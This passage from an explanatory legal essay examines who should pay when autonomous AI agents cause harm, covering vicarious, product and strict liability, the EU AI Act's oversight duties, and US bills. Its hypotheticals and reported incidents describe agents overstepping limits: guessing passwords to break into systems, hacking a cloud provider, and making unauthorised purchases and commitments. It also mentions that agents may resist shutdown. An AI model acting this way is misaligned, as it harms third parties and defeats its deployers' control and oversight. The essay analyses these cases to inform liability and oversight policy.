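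Vicarious liability also removes the manager's incentive to leave the log unread, because the wholesaler has to pay whether or not anyone knew of the danger.

But the example assumes that the wholesaler can pay. If it has only $50,000, a $5 million judgment deters it no more than a $50,000 one. Russell describes vicarious liability as a partial answer to the "judgment proof problem", in which the wrongdoer has no assets worth suing for, but a small company that deploys a powerful agent may have the same problem. Insurance helps the victim, though it can make the deployer less careful unless the insurer charges less for good monitoring. Lior expects insurers to acquire the data to set accurate premiums as the risks become more familiar. Until then, the wholesaler and its insurer may both lack figures as precise as those in the table.

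Outsiders can take precautions too. An importer that expects the wholesaler to cover every loss may neglect its own security. Courts can deal with this by reducing damages when the victim was careless, as they do elsewhere in tort law.

### Can an agent commit a tort?

Read literally, the requirement that an employee commit a tort would defeat this claim, as it would a negligent supervision claim, because the law does not recognise the AI agent as a person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency also treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them and holds that programs cannot be principals or agents in the legal sense. Kolt notes, however, that the Restatement qualifies this with the words "at present" and cites only one article in support. Scholars disagree about whether a program can be a legal agent, and some would make the answer depend on how autonomous the program is.

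Huberman proposes judging the machine's outward behaviour by the standard of a reasonable person. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether a reasonable driver would have seen the sign and avoided the collision. If so, the court treats the car's conduct as negligent and makes the deployer pay. Nobody has to find the fault in the car's software, which could require expensive expert evidence.

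An example Huberman takes from the law professor Ryan Abbott helps explain why a machine's action might deserve this treatment. A crane operator misjudges a location and drops a steel frame on a passer-by. In a second case, the operator does everything right but the crane is defective and tips over. In a third, a computer operates the crane and makes the same mistake as the first operator. Existing law would tend to treat the computer's mistake as a product defect, like the one that tipped the crane. Abbott thinks it is more like the human operator's mistake, since the computer has taken over the operator's job and failed at it in the same way.

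Under this approach, a court could treat an agent's conduct as an action without deciding whether the agent really intends anything. Huberman borrows here from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, a person playing chess against a computer does better by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its code. Huberman calls the court's version of this a legal fiction. The agent would be a "pure legal agent", which can create liability for its deployer but has no rights or duties of its own.

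Such a fiction is fairly easy to accept in cases of carelessness, because negligence law already uses an external standard. A driver who misses a stop sign is liable even if he was doing his best.

Fraud and deliberate interference with property are harder, because those torts depend partly on what the wrongdoer intended. Ayres and Balkin point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, which creates a gap wherever liability depends on intent. Courts have dealt with a similar problem with companies by attributing senior officers' intentions to the company, but there may be no intention behind the agent's break-in to attribute. A court would have to infer one from the agent's conduct, such as guessing passwords until one worked. This seems reasonable enough in the importer's case, where a human buyer who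 did the same thing could hardly call it an accident. The inference would be less convincing if the agent had followed a faulty link into a system it had no permission to enter.

O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose a more direct solution, in which legislatures would impose legal duties on AI agents themselves. They compare this change to the invention of corporate personhood. An agent could then break a duty of its own, and its deployer could answer for the breach. The proposal goes further than Huberman's, which gives the agent no legal status apart from its relationship with the deployer.

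None of these solutions would avoid the rules on pure economic loss. If the agent carelessly gave a stranger a wrong delivery date and the stranger lost a sale, there would usually be no tort for the wholesaler to answer for, just as if a human buyer had made the mistake.

### Employee or independent contractor?

Even if an agent can commit something like a tort, it may not resemble an employee. *Acting with AI* argues that someone who sets only the goal is more like the client of an independent contractor. A client decides what they want and lets the contractor choose how to do it. Users often do the same when they ask an AI agent to book a flight or arrange a meeting without specifying the steps.

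One example in *Acting with AI* is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman had chosen the goal, but the agent chose whom to contact, what to offer and how to negotiate. The paper would direct liability towards the "developer or deployer" who built the agent's capabilities without proper limits, and would not automatically hold a user in Heyneman's position responsible for the agent's methods. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to make payments might still share the blame.

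Terminology matters here because the wholesaler set a broad goal, as Heyneman did, but also supplied the payment card, the email account and the limits. It is therefore responsible for some of the choices that *Acting with AI* would hold against a deployer. The comparison with a contractor's client is more persuasive for a private user who buys a finished product and types one sentence into it.

The Restatement's definition of control includes the *right* to control the manner of the work, so an employer cannot escape liability merely by leaving its staff alone. The wholesaler never told the agent how to write to the rice supplier, but it could have. It could also require approval for each order, remove a tool, rewrite the instructions halfway through the month or stop the agent at any moment. The power to stop the work is not conclusive by itself, since a client can often dismiss a contractor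 too. But a client who hires a builder usually has no right to dictate how the builder lays each brick.

Recent cases about gig workers show how a court might apply the test. In *Bongiovi v. Pulla* (2024), which Russell discusses, a New York court ruled that Uber was not vicariously liable for an accident caused by one of its drivers. Uber had argued that it did not control the driver, who could work for other platforms and accept as many or as few passengers as he liked. The wholesaler's agent, by contrast, does not choose its hours, turn down orders or buy for competitors. It also fails the other tests for running its own business, because it uses the wholesaler's card and accounts and cannot make a profit or suffer a loss.

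A company that runs the agent as a service fits the role of contractor better than the agent itself does. If the software firm hosted the agent, set its limits, watched its log and just delivered stock recommendations or completed orders, the wholesaler would look much more like an ordinary client, and the importer could sue the firm. The ordinary rule protects the client partly because the contractor is a separate business that can answer for its own torts and buy its own insurance. An AI agent can do neither, so treating it as the contractor would excuse the wholesaler and leave the importer with no one else to sue, unless the importer could prove a case against the developer or the software firm.

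Drawing on the work of the philosopher Matthew Oliver, Kolt raises a further problem with the control test. If liability increases with control, a deployer can reduce its liability by controlling its agent less. The wholesaler that required approval for large orders would look like an employer, while a competitor that told its agent to "keep us stocked" and left it unsupervised would look like a client. The test would then penalise supervision, which it was meant to encourage. A court could avoid this result by focusing on how much control the deployer could have exercised.

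The law also makes exceptions for some work done by contractors. Certain duties are "non-delegable", which means that a business remains liable if the contractor it hires to perform them is careless. In many American states, for instance, a shop is liable to a customer who slips on a floor that its maintenance contractor carelessly left unsafe. Courts may make a similar exception for especially dangerous work, such as blasting. A hospital that used an agent to manage its patients' treatment might therefore remain liable even if a court regarded the agent as a contractor.

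These exceptions would help the importer less. A duty has to exist before it can be non-delegable, and the wholesaler may never have owed the importer a duty to protect its computers. Buying rice is not dangerous work either. Huberman rejects comparing autonomous machines to explosives or wild animals, because some machines will be safer than the people they replace. Agents with wide access to other companies' systems may come to count as dangerous, but a court would need evidence of the particular risk, not just a general fear of AI.

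### Where the comparison with employment runs out

Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problems that AI agents create but does not argue that courts should apply it to them directly, partly because it developed around human beings. An employer can offer an employee a bonus for good work and threaten to dismiss or sue a dishonest one. Money, reputation and freedom may not motivate an AI agent. Kolt adds that an agent's failures often come from a lack of competence, which better incentives would not fix. Giving agents a financial interest of their own could make matters worse, because they could then gain by acting against their deployers.

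This difference is real, but it affects the agent's incentives and not the wholesaler's. Vicarious liability gives the wholesaler a reason to narrow the agent's access or take it off the job. But Kolt warns that stopping an agent may be expensive when important work depends on it, and that some agents may be able to resist being shut down. Monitoring an agent that works faster than people can follow may also be impractical. A court applying negligence might excuse the wholesaler for not doing what was impractical, whereas under vicarious liability the wholesaler would have to pay for the harm or choose a job it could monitor.

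Agents that recruit other agents complicate the comparison further. In agency law, a human agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An AI agent cannot take on that responsibility. If the purchasing agent had another program contact the importer, a court following the employer analogy would have to decide whether the wholesaler was responsible for what both programs did.

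It would also have to decide who the employer is. Lior would choose whoever can most influence the system through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Early in a system's development this will often be its designer or manufacturer, but Lior expects it to be the operator or owner more often as use spreads. Where several parties share control, they would be jointly and severally liable, so the importer could collect the full amount from any of them. Huberman leaves the choice between users and distributors open. Treating the user as the employer makes sense because the agent pursues the user's goals, but the manufacturer built the dispositions that determine how it pursues them.

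The case for holding the wholesaler liable is fairly strong. It runs the agent for profit, chose its access, can buy insurance and can include the cost in its grocery prices. The case is much weaker for Alice, who wanted to join a popular class and whose errand-running agent hacked a cloud provider while she slept. She has no customers to share the cost with, probably no suitable insurance, and little ability to judge the agent's safety beforehand. Yet a strict version of the employer rule could make her pay for the theft of other people's identities.

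Kolt's alternative to the control test would distinguish these cases more directly. It considers each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to put things right afterwards, including its access to safety tests and its power to change the agent's design. The wholesaler is reasonably well placed to do both. In Alice's case, the company that built the agent would usually have had more relevant information, more power to prevent the hack and more money to compensate the people it harmed.

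## The view that developers should bear the loss

Under Kolt's test, the company that built Alice's agent would usually pay for the hack. Some scholars and legislators would have developers bear the loss more generally, even when the deployer is a business whose staff could have watched the log. The wholesaler's case involves two developers: the AI company that trained the model and the software firm that built the purchasing agent around it.

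### Who can prevent a departure most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in 1970 that accident law should generally place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the least expense. For many departures, that party is the developer. If a model tends to guess passwords when a website denies it access, the tendency probably comes from its training, and the developer can test for it and try to train it away, while the wholesaler can only wait for it to appear in the log.

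A developer's fix also reaches every customer at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses run the same purchasing agent and, as in the earlier example, each agent causes outsiders an average loss of $1,000 a month if nobody reads its log. If every business pays $400 a month for close reading, together they spend $400,000 and reduce the total monthly loss from $1 million to $200,000. A developer might achieve the same reduction by spending $100,000 a month on testing and retraining. Close reading would then no longer be worth $400, because it could prevent only part of the $200 loss remaining per business.

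Supervision also tends to catch problems too late, as it would have in the four-minute break-in at the importer. Even experts can be slow to notice, and a grocery wholesaler is unlikely to do better. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a Reuters report cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026).

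An economist might reply that it hardly matters who pays first. If deployers were liable, they would pay more for safer agents, which would give developers a reason to build them. That may work for a supermarket chain that can test agents itself and negotiate its contracts. But a small wholesaler cannot easily tell whether an agent is safe or just well advertised, and it normally has to accept the developer's standard terms.

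But developers are not the ones who can most easily prevent every departure. The wholesaler can take a minute to set a spending limit that blocks an absurdly large order. Developers' safeguards also fail. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before such purchases, but the reporter had logged it into a grocery account that held his payment details.

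### Product liability

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. Gabison and Xian list three kinds of defect in American law. A manufacturing defect is a fault in a particular item, such as a crack in one bottle. A design defect affects every item made to the same plan, and a warning defect means the product lacks adequate instructions or warnings. Anyone harmed by the product can sue any business in the supply chain, so the importer would not need a contract with either developer to sue.

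Design claims are closer to negligence, although lawyers often call this liability strict. In many states, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. For the purchasing agent, the alternative might be a model trained to stop when a website rejects its password, or a scaffold that blocks repeated log-in attempts. The developer could answer that an agent completes fewer orders if it stops at every obstacle. The court would then weigh that loss of usefulness against the harm avoided.

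It may be hard to prove that the alternative design would have prevented the break-in, because the same model can behave differently each time it faces the same situation. The importer's expert could reconstruct the situation and run both versions many times. Suppose the original agent breaks in 12 times in 1,000 runs and the alternative only 3 times. The alternative prevents about three-quarters of the break-ins, so it would more likely than not have prevented this one. If the alternative still broke in 8 times, it would have prevented only a third, and the claim would probably fail even though the original design was worse. The expert would also need the exact model the agent used that day, which the developer may have since replaced.

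A warning claim concerns what the developer told its customers. IMDA's group thought a model developer might reasonably disclose gaps in how well its model follows instructions, or how often it asks for human confirmation. But the group found it hard to say which risks the developer of a general-purpose agent should mention, beyond saying that agents can act unpredictably. The wholesaler can't act on a warning that general. If the software firm had said that the agent sometimes tries to get around blocked log-ins during long tasks, the wholesaler could have restricted its web access. The importer would never see such a warning, so it would be protected only if the wholesaler acted on it.

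The importer would also have to persuade the court that the agent is a product. American courts have usually treated standalone software as a service, according to Haykel. This may be changing. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot app to proceed without deciding whether the app was defective. Ramakrishnan lists other situations where product liability may not fit, including when a developer releases an open-source model or uses its own model internally. Because the doctrine generally excludes pure economic loss, the importer would again have to argue that the outage damaged its property.

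### Abnormally dangerous activities

People who carry on certain dangerous activities must pay for any harm that results, however careful they were. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. This rule is stricter than product liability because the injured person does not have to prove a defect.

The best-known English authority is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and they failed to seal some disused mine shafts under it. The water burst through and flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable although he had not been careless himself. Under the rule that developed from the case, someone who brings a dangerous thing onto their land for a non-natural use is liable if it escapes and causes damage.

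Some members of IMDA's group thought this was a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others hesitated to call agents dangerous. A court would also have to stretch the idea of an escape from land to cover an agent that reaches the importer's server over the internet. The case also does not clearly support making developers pay, because the mill owner used the reservoir much as the wholesaler used its agent, and the developers are closer to the contractors who built the reservoir badly.

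The Restatement (Third) of Torts treats an activity as abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Running an agent probably already fails the second requirement, since *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines all use AI agents and tools. Weil avoids this problem by comparing dynamite to the *development* of the most advanced models, which only a few companies do.

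In the first requirement, "everyone involved" includes deployers, so if ordinary supervision would remove most of the danger, the activity is not abnormally dangerous. Porcaro argues that advanced AI poses some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. If so, the case for strict liability is stronger, though a court would still have to decide whether damage to computer systems is physical harm. A spice importer's loss of two days' sales probably would not count as physical harm.

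### The European directive

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes software developers liable for defects by treating software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, while the 1985 rules continue to govern earlier products.

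A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. To make proof easier, the directive lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if the developer refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

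The directive is much less generous about the kinds of loss it covers. Individuals can claim for:

- death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless they used it for professional purposes.

Pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim. Companies cannot claim for their own losses at all, so the importer would get nothing. The victims of identity theft in Alice's case lost money and privacy but suffered no injury or property damage, so they would generally have to rely on other laws.

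A deployer counts as the manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others or puts it into service. Typing an instruction and setting a spending limit would hardly count as substantial modification. The directive does not otherwise require the wholesaler to watch its agent, though national negligence law might.

### Two proposals in Congress

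The Trump administration also says it wants developers to pay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that holding AI's creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But the administration would rely on existing law, and Eastland found few precedents on who pays for harm caused by a rogue agent. Members of both parties have therefore proposed new statutes.

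The *AI LEAD Act* (*S. 2937*), a US Senate bill, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The bill makes a developer liable on any of four grounds: it was careless in designing the system, it was careless in providing instructions and warnings, the system failed to live up to an express promise, or a defect made the system unreasonably dangerous. Only the last is strict liability, which applies even if the developer took all possible care. The bill's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the system, so a developer could not easily argue that an ability to guess passwords was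 never part of the design. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, which makes the bill much broader than the European directive.

The bill would treat a deployer as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or causes the harm by intentionally misusing it, contrary to its intended use. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters the system's purpose, function or use. A deployer that has neither modified the system in this way nor misused it can ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is before the court and able to pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay in its place, but can then try to recover the money from the developer. People could also sue over harm that occurred before the bill became law, according to Durbin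 and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a stricter rule. Her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the Act would make it easier for third parties to sue. Trahan released the text as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. A discussion draft invites comments and has no legal force. To become a bill, it must be formally introduced by a member of Congress.

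Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that one proposal, the Hawley–Murphy bill, would make operators as well as developers liable for hacking by agents.

### The dispute over strict liability

*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and leave nobody liable under current law. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) also quotes his view that the common law is flexible enough to adapt to new situations. That view is compatible with his call for legislation,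 since courts may eventually reach the right result but a statute could do so sooner.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, injured people would have to prove that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

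Weil and Ohm mostly argue about what the law should be, whereas Calo predicts what judges will do. Calo's prediction seems sound, because judges have traditionally kept strict liability for a short list of unusual dangers, and a purchasing agent looks more like office software than dynamite. If legislators want developers to pay without proof of fault, they will probably have to pass a statute.

IMDA's group discussed how such a statute might work. Actors such as the model developer, the agent builder and the deployer could share liability, and the victim could sue any of them. They would then divide the damages according to how much control each had. Working out those shares could take years of technical evidence, so one well-funded actor might pay the victim first and recover contributions from the others later. The victim would no longer have to find out whether the training, the scaffold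 or the instructions caused the agent's departure.

Some members objected that developers would face open-ended exposure. A kettle manufacturer can roughly estimate how many fires a defect might cause, but harm from an agent can spread from one system to another, and companies that cannot estimate their losses may stay out of a market. The group considered limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or sales to consumers, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. In Alice's case, a one-step limit might compensate the cloud provider that her agent hacked but not the customers whose documents leaked. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) similarly recommends strict liability for only some AI harms, with compulsory insurance for certain uses.

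Another objection was that people who do not pay for an agent's mistakes have less reason to use it carefully. If the developer always pays, the wholesaler may give its agent an unlimited card and never open the log. Some members also feared that developers would stop investing in safety if careful and careless companies had to pay alike. This second fear is largely misplaced, because a developer that pays for every break-in saves money by preventing them, just as an employer under vicarious liability saves money by supervising. The worry about deployers is more serious because they would no longer bear a share of the loss.

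Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, also warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development, where a developer often cannot withdraw a model once others have copied it, and could push AI companies into competing with their own customers. A developer that must pay for whatever a wholesaler does with its agent may prefer to sell the purchasing service itself.

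### What the deployer would still owe

Deployers can still have some duties even if developers bear primary responsibility. Anat Lior, who in earlier work expected liability to fall increasingly on operators, told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. Lior added that companies that deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

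Juries can divide a loss in this way. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a Florida jury put a third of the blame for a fatal crash on Tesla, whose Autopilot system was steering the car, and the rest on the driver, who should have been watching the road. Haykel describes it as the first time an American jury found a maker liable for an Autopilot-related crash. The jury expected the driver to keep watch even though people are notoriously bad at monitoring a machine that works well nearly all the time.

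The wholesaler's remaining duties would follow from what it controls. It would still have to limit the agent's access and respond to warning signs, as it would under negligence law. It should also use the agent as the software firm intended, keep the built-in safeguards on, install safety updates and report alarming log entries to the firm, which may be able to correct the fault for its other customers. It would not have to search a hundred actions a day for flaws in the model's training, which it could not repair.

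The AI LEAD Act would require less than this. Suppose again that the manager read about the guessed passwords and did nothing. The software firm intended the agent to buy stock, and leaving it running is probably neither a substantial modification nor an intentional misuse. The court would therefore dismiss the wholesaler from the federal case if the developers could pay. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, so the importer might still bring a state negligence claim, but the wholesaler would surely argue that the claim conflicts with the bill.

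The importer might not be able to use the federal claim. The bill's headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", but its list of who may sue includes individuals, classes of individuals and government attorneys, not companies. If the sponsors want to protect businesses such as the importer, they need to add companies to the list.

A more balanced rule would let the importer recover from the developers without proving that they were careless, then let the developers claim a contribution from the wholesaler if it had been careless. If the wholesaler had limited the agent's access sensibly and the log contained no warning, the AI company and the software firm would bear the whole cost of the third-week break-in. If the manager had read about the guessed passwords and left the agent running, the wholesaler would owe the developers a substantial part of that cost.

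## The view that supervision duties should be set by law in advance

If the wholesaler has to pay when it was careless, someone has to decide what counts as careless. The stock manager needs to know on the first morning, but a court might not decide until years later, and then only for one agent and one injured importer. Some legislators would therefore write the main supervision duties into law, so that deployers know them in advance and a regulator can enforce them before an agent harms anyone.

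Steven Shavell, an American economist, argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works better than regulation when a business knows more about its risks than a regulator does. The threat of damages leaves the business free to find the cheapest precaution. Regulation works better when the business could not pay for the harm, or when its victims may never sue.

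The wholesaler's case gives reasons both for and against setting supervision duties in advance. An official would know much less than the manager about which orders are absurd. But the wholesaler might be unable to pay for serious harm, and the importer may never discover that an AI agent crashed its ordering system. A regulator can fine a business for running an agent that nobody supervises, even if no victim can prove loss and causation. The fine goes to the state, however, and the importer gets nothing from it.

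### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains the best-known written duties for deployers. Most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if its developer intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or school admissions.

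Restocking a warehouse is not on the list of high-risk uses. A wholesaler in Antwerp whose agent was sold only for purchasing would owe none of the high-risk duties, even if the agent ran for a year with no spending limit, because the classification depends on the agent's intended use.

Many agents, however, are sold for general use. The European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its developer presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. On a literal reading, a wholesaler that used such an agent only to buy rice would still be deploying a high-risk system, which seems odd.

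Under the EU's draft guidelines, developers cannot avoid a high-risk classification by dividing the work among several agents. The draft treats linked systems as one if the output of each influences the decision, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). Adding a person doesn't avoid the classification either, the law firm Arthur Cox explains, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

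A deployer can also add to its own duties by changing how it uses an agent. If the wholesaler had its purchasing agent screen applicants for warehouse jobs, it would change the agent's intended purpose and might take on the developer's much heavier duties. Alice would have no duties under the Act, because it does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers.

### When the duties start

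The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The official reason was that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, but developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Many agents may soon lose the exemption, because developers keep replacing the underlying model, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

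A milder duty already covers the Antwerp wholesaler. Every business deployer must take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy", roughly their ability to use AI sensibly. The Act originally required deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but the 2026 amendment expressly removes any need to guarantee one. The wholesaler must therefore do something to help the stock manager understand the agent, but it can meet this duty even if the manager still understands the agent badly.

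### Logging, oversight and the deployer's duties

The Act, which the European Commission publishes online, deals with supervision mainly in Article 12 on logging, Article 14 on design for human oversight and Article 26 on deployers' duties. Suppose the wholesaler buys a second agent, this one built for recruitment, and has it screen applicants for a month.

Article 12 mainly binds the developer. The agent must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so the developer has to work out what a recruitment agent's log should contain.

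Under Article 14, the developer must design the agent so that people can effectively oversee it while it runs. The developer can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Overseers must be able to understand the agent's limits, notice when it malfunctions, overrule it and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The measures must match the risks, the context and the agent's degree of autonomy, so an agent that works alone for a month should have stronger oversight than a program that suggests interview questions.

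Article 26 then applies to the wholesaler. The table leaves out duties that have little to do with supervision, such as telling applicants that an AI system is involved.

| Duty under Article 26 | For the recruitment agent | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Take measures to ensure use follows the instructions | Keep to the developer's limits on which decisions the agent may take | What to do when the instructions are vague |
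| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Choose someone who understands the agent and may overrule it | How much of that person's day the job should take |
| Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions | Review shortlists and logs as the developer directs | How often and how closely, if the developer does not specify |
| Suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities if there is reason to think the system may present a risk | Stop the agent if it seems to be rejecting older applicants because of their age | How strong the suspicion must be |
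| Report a serious incident immediately | Tell the developer first, then the authorities | Little, once the deployer has identified an incident |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Save the logs that the wholesaler controls | Who keeps them if the developer hosts the agent |

Six months is short for anyone planning a lawsuit. An importer may need longer than that just to find out whose agent broke in, and plaintiffs usually have years to sue. The Act does require a longer period where the system's purpose makes one appropriate.

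A deployer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized business, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Are the deployer's duties too thin?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act demands too little of deployers. The developer must design and explain oversight measures, but on their reading the deployer does not have to implement them. They describe the monitoring duty as passive observation, followed by suspension if a risk appears. They find such light duties hard to justify because deployers are closest to what the agent does.

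Article 26 is somewhat stronger than this. Its first paragraph requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that use follows the instructions, and under Article 13 those instructions must cover the oversight measures. The third paragraph preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider" ("provider" is the Act's word for the developer). That freedom seems to concern how the deployer implements the measures, since protecting it would make little sense if the deployer could ignore them. If the instructions require a person to confirm every rejection and the wholesaler switches that step off, it is probably breaking the Act.

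The critique is more persuasive about how much depends on the instructions. A developer that recommends only "periodic review" gives its customers very few specific duties to breach. A developer could also tell customers to check every action, which nobody running a month-long job would do, and then blame them when something goes wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software companies have sometimes shifted risk onto users in a similar way. The Commission has to publish guidelines on Article 26, and these could set a sensible minimum.

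Unlike negligence law, the duty to suspend is also limited to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose purchasing agents did count as high-risk, and the manager read in the second week that the agent had been guessing passwords on a supplier's website. Unless personal data was at stake, the manager could argue that the duty didn't cover the supplier's commercial interests.

The other main criticism concerns Article 14, which, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, assumes that an agent's behaviour can be made understandable to people in real time and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically feasible. An automatic emergency stop needs a trigger, and a designer cannot specify triggers for situations that nobody has imagined. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there is none if the recruitment agent has already sent 300 rejection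 emails.

Article 14 leaves room for other methods. It requires effective oversight "as appropriate and proportionate", which need not mean that somebody reads each action as it happens. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in its guide to the Act that Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, where appropriate. A rule in the scaffold that holds all rejection emails until morning would be such a constraint, and it would work even if nobody could follow the agent's reasoning. But recitals are not binding, and a developer that took Article 14 literally might spend its money on a dashboard that the person supervising the agent cannot keep up with.

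### Singapore's guidance and proposals in Congress

Singapore's IMDA, which also organised the discussion of Alice's case, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and has four parts. Organisations should assess risks and limit them in advance, for instance by restricting an agent's tools and data. They should make particular people accountable and require human approval at important checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions. They should use technical controls, including testing before launch, gradual rollout and continuous monitoring. And they should give users the information and training to use agents responsibly.

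This advice would help the wholesaler more than the AI Act does, because it covers agents that do ordinary office work. The manager could learn that a large payment should wait for approval, and that somebody should check whether approvers review requests carefully or approve them automatically. But the framework is voluntary, so IMDA cannot fine a business for ignoring it.

The United States has no comparable federal duties. On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a White House commitment to "layers of controls and audits", which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, replied the next day that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments alone.

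Josh Hawley announced a bill on the day of the signing, and Graham reported on 1 October that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced it. Hawley told Roll Call that the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Paul Ohm warned at the Senate hearing that such penalties can be hard to impose because prosecutors may have to prove intent. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

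Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. A wholesaler that read about the guessed passwords and left the agent running might qualify. One that never opened the log might not, so a recklessness standard would give managers another reason to leave it unread. It would also tell the manager much less than a list of duties would about what to do on the first morning. (Another proposal, Senator Warner's office's *AI AGENT Act*, would create a federal registry of trusted agents, but mainly to protect their users and promote competition.)

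### A precedent in automated trading

For more than a decade, regulators have imposed detailed supervision duties on brokers that use unattended trading software. These programs send thousands of orders a second to stock exchanges, far too many for anyone to approve individually.

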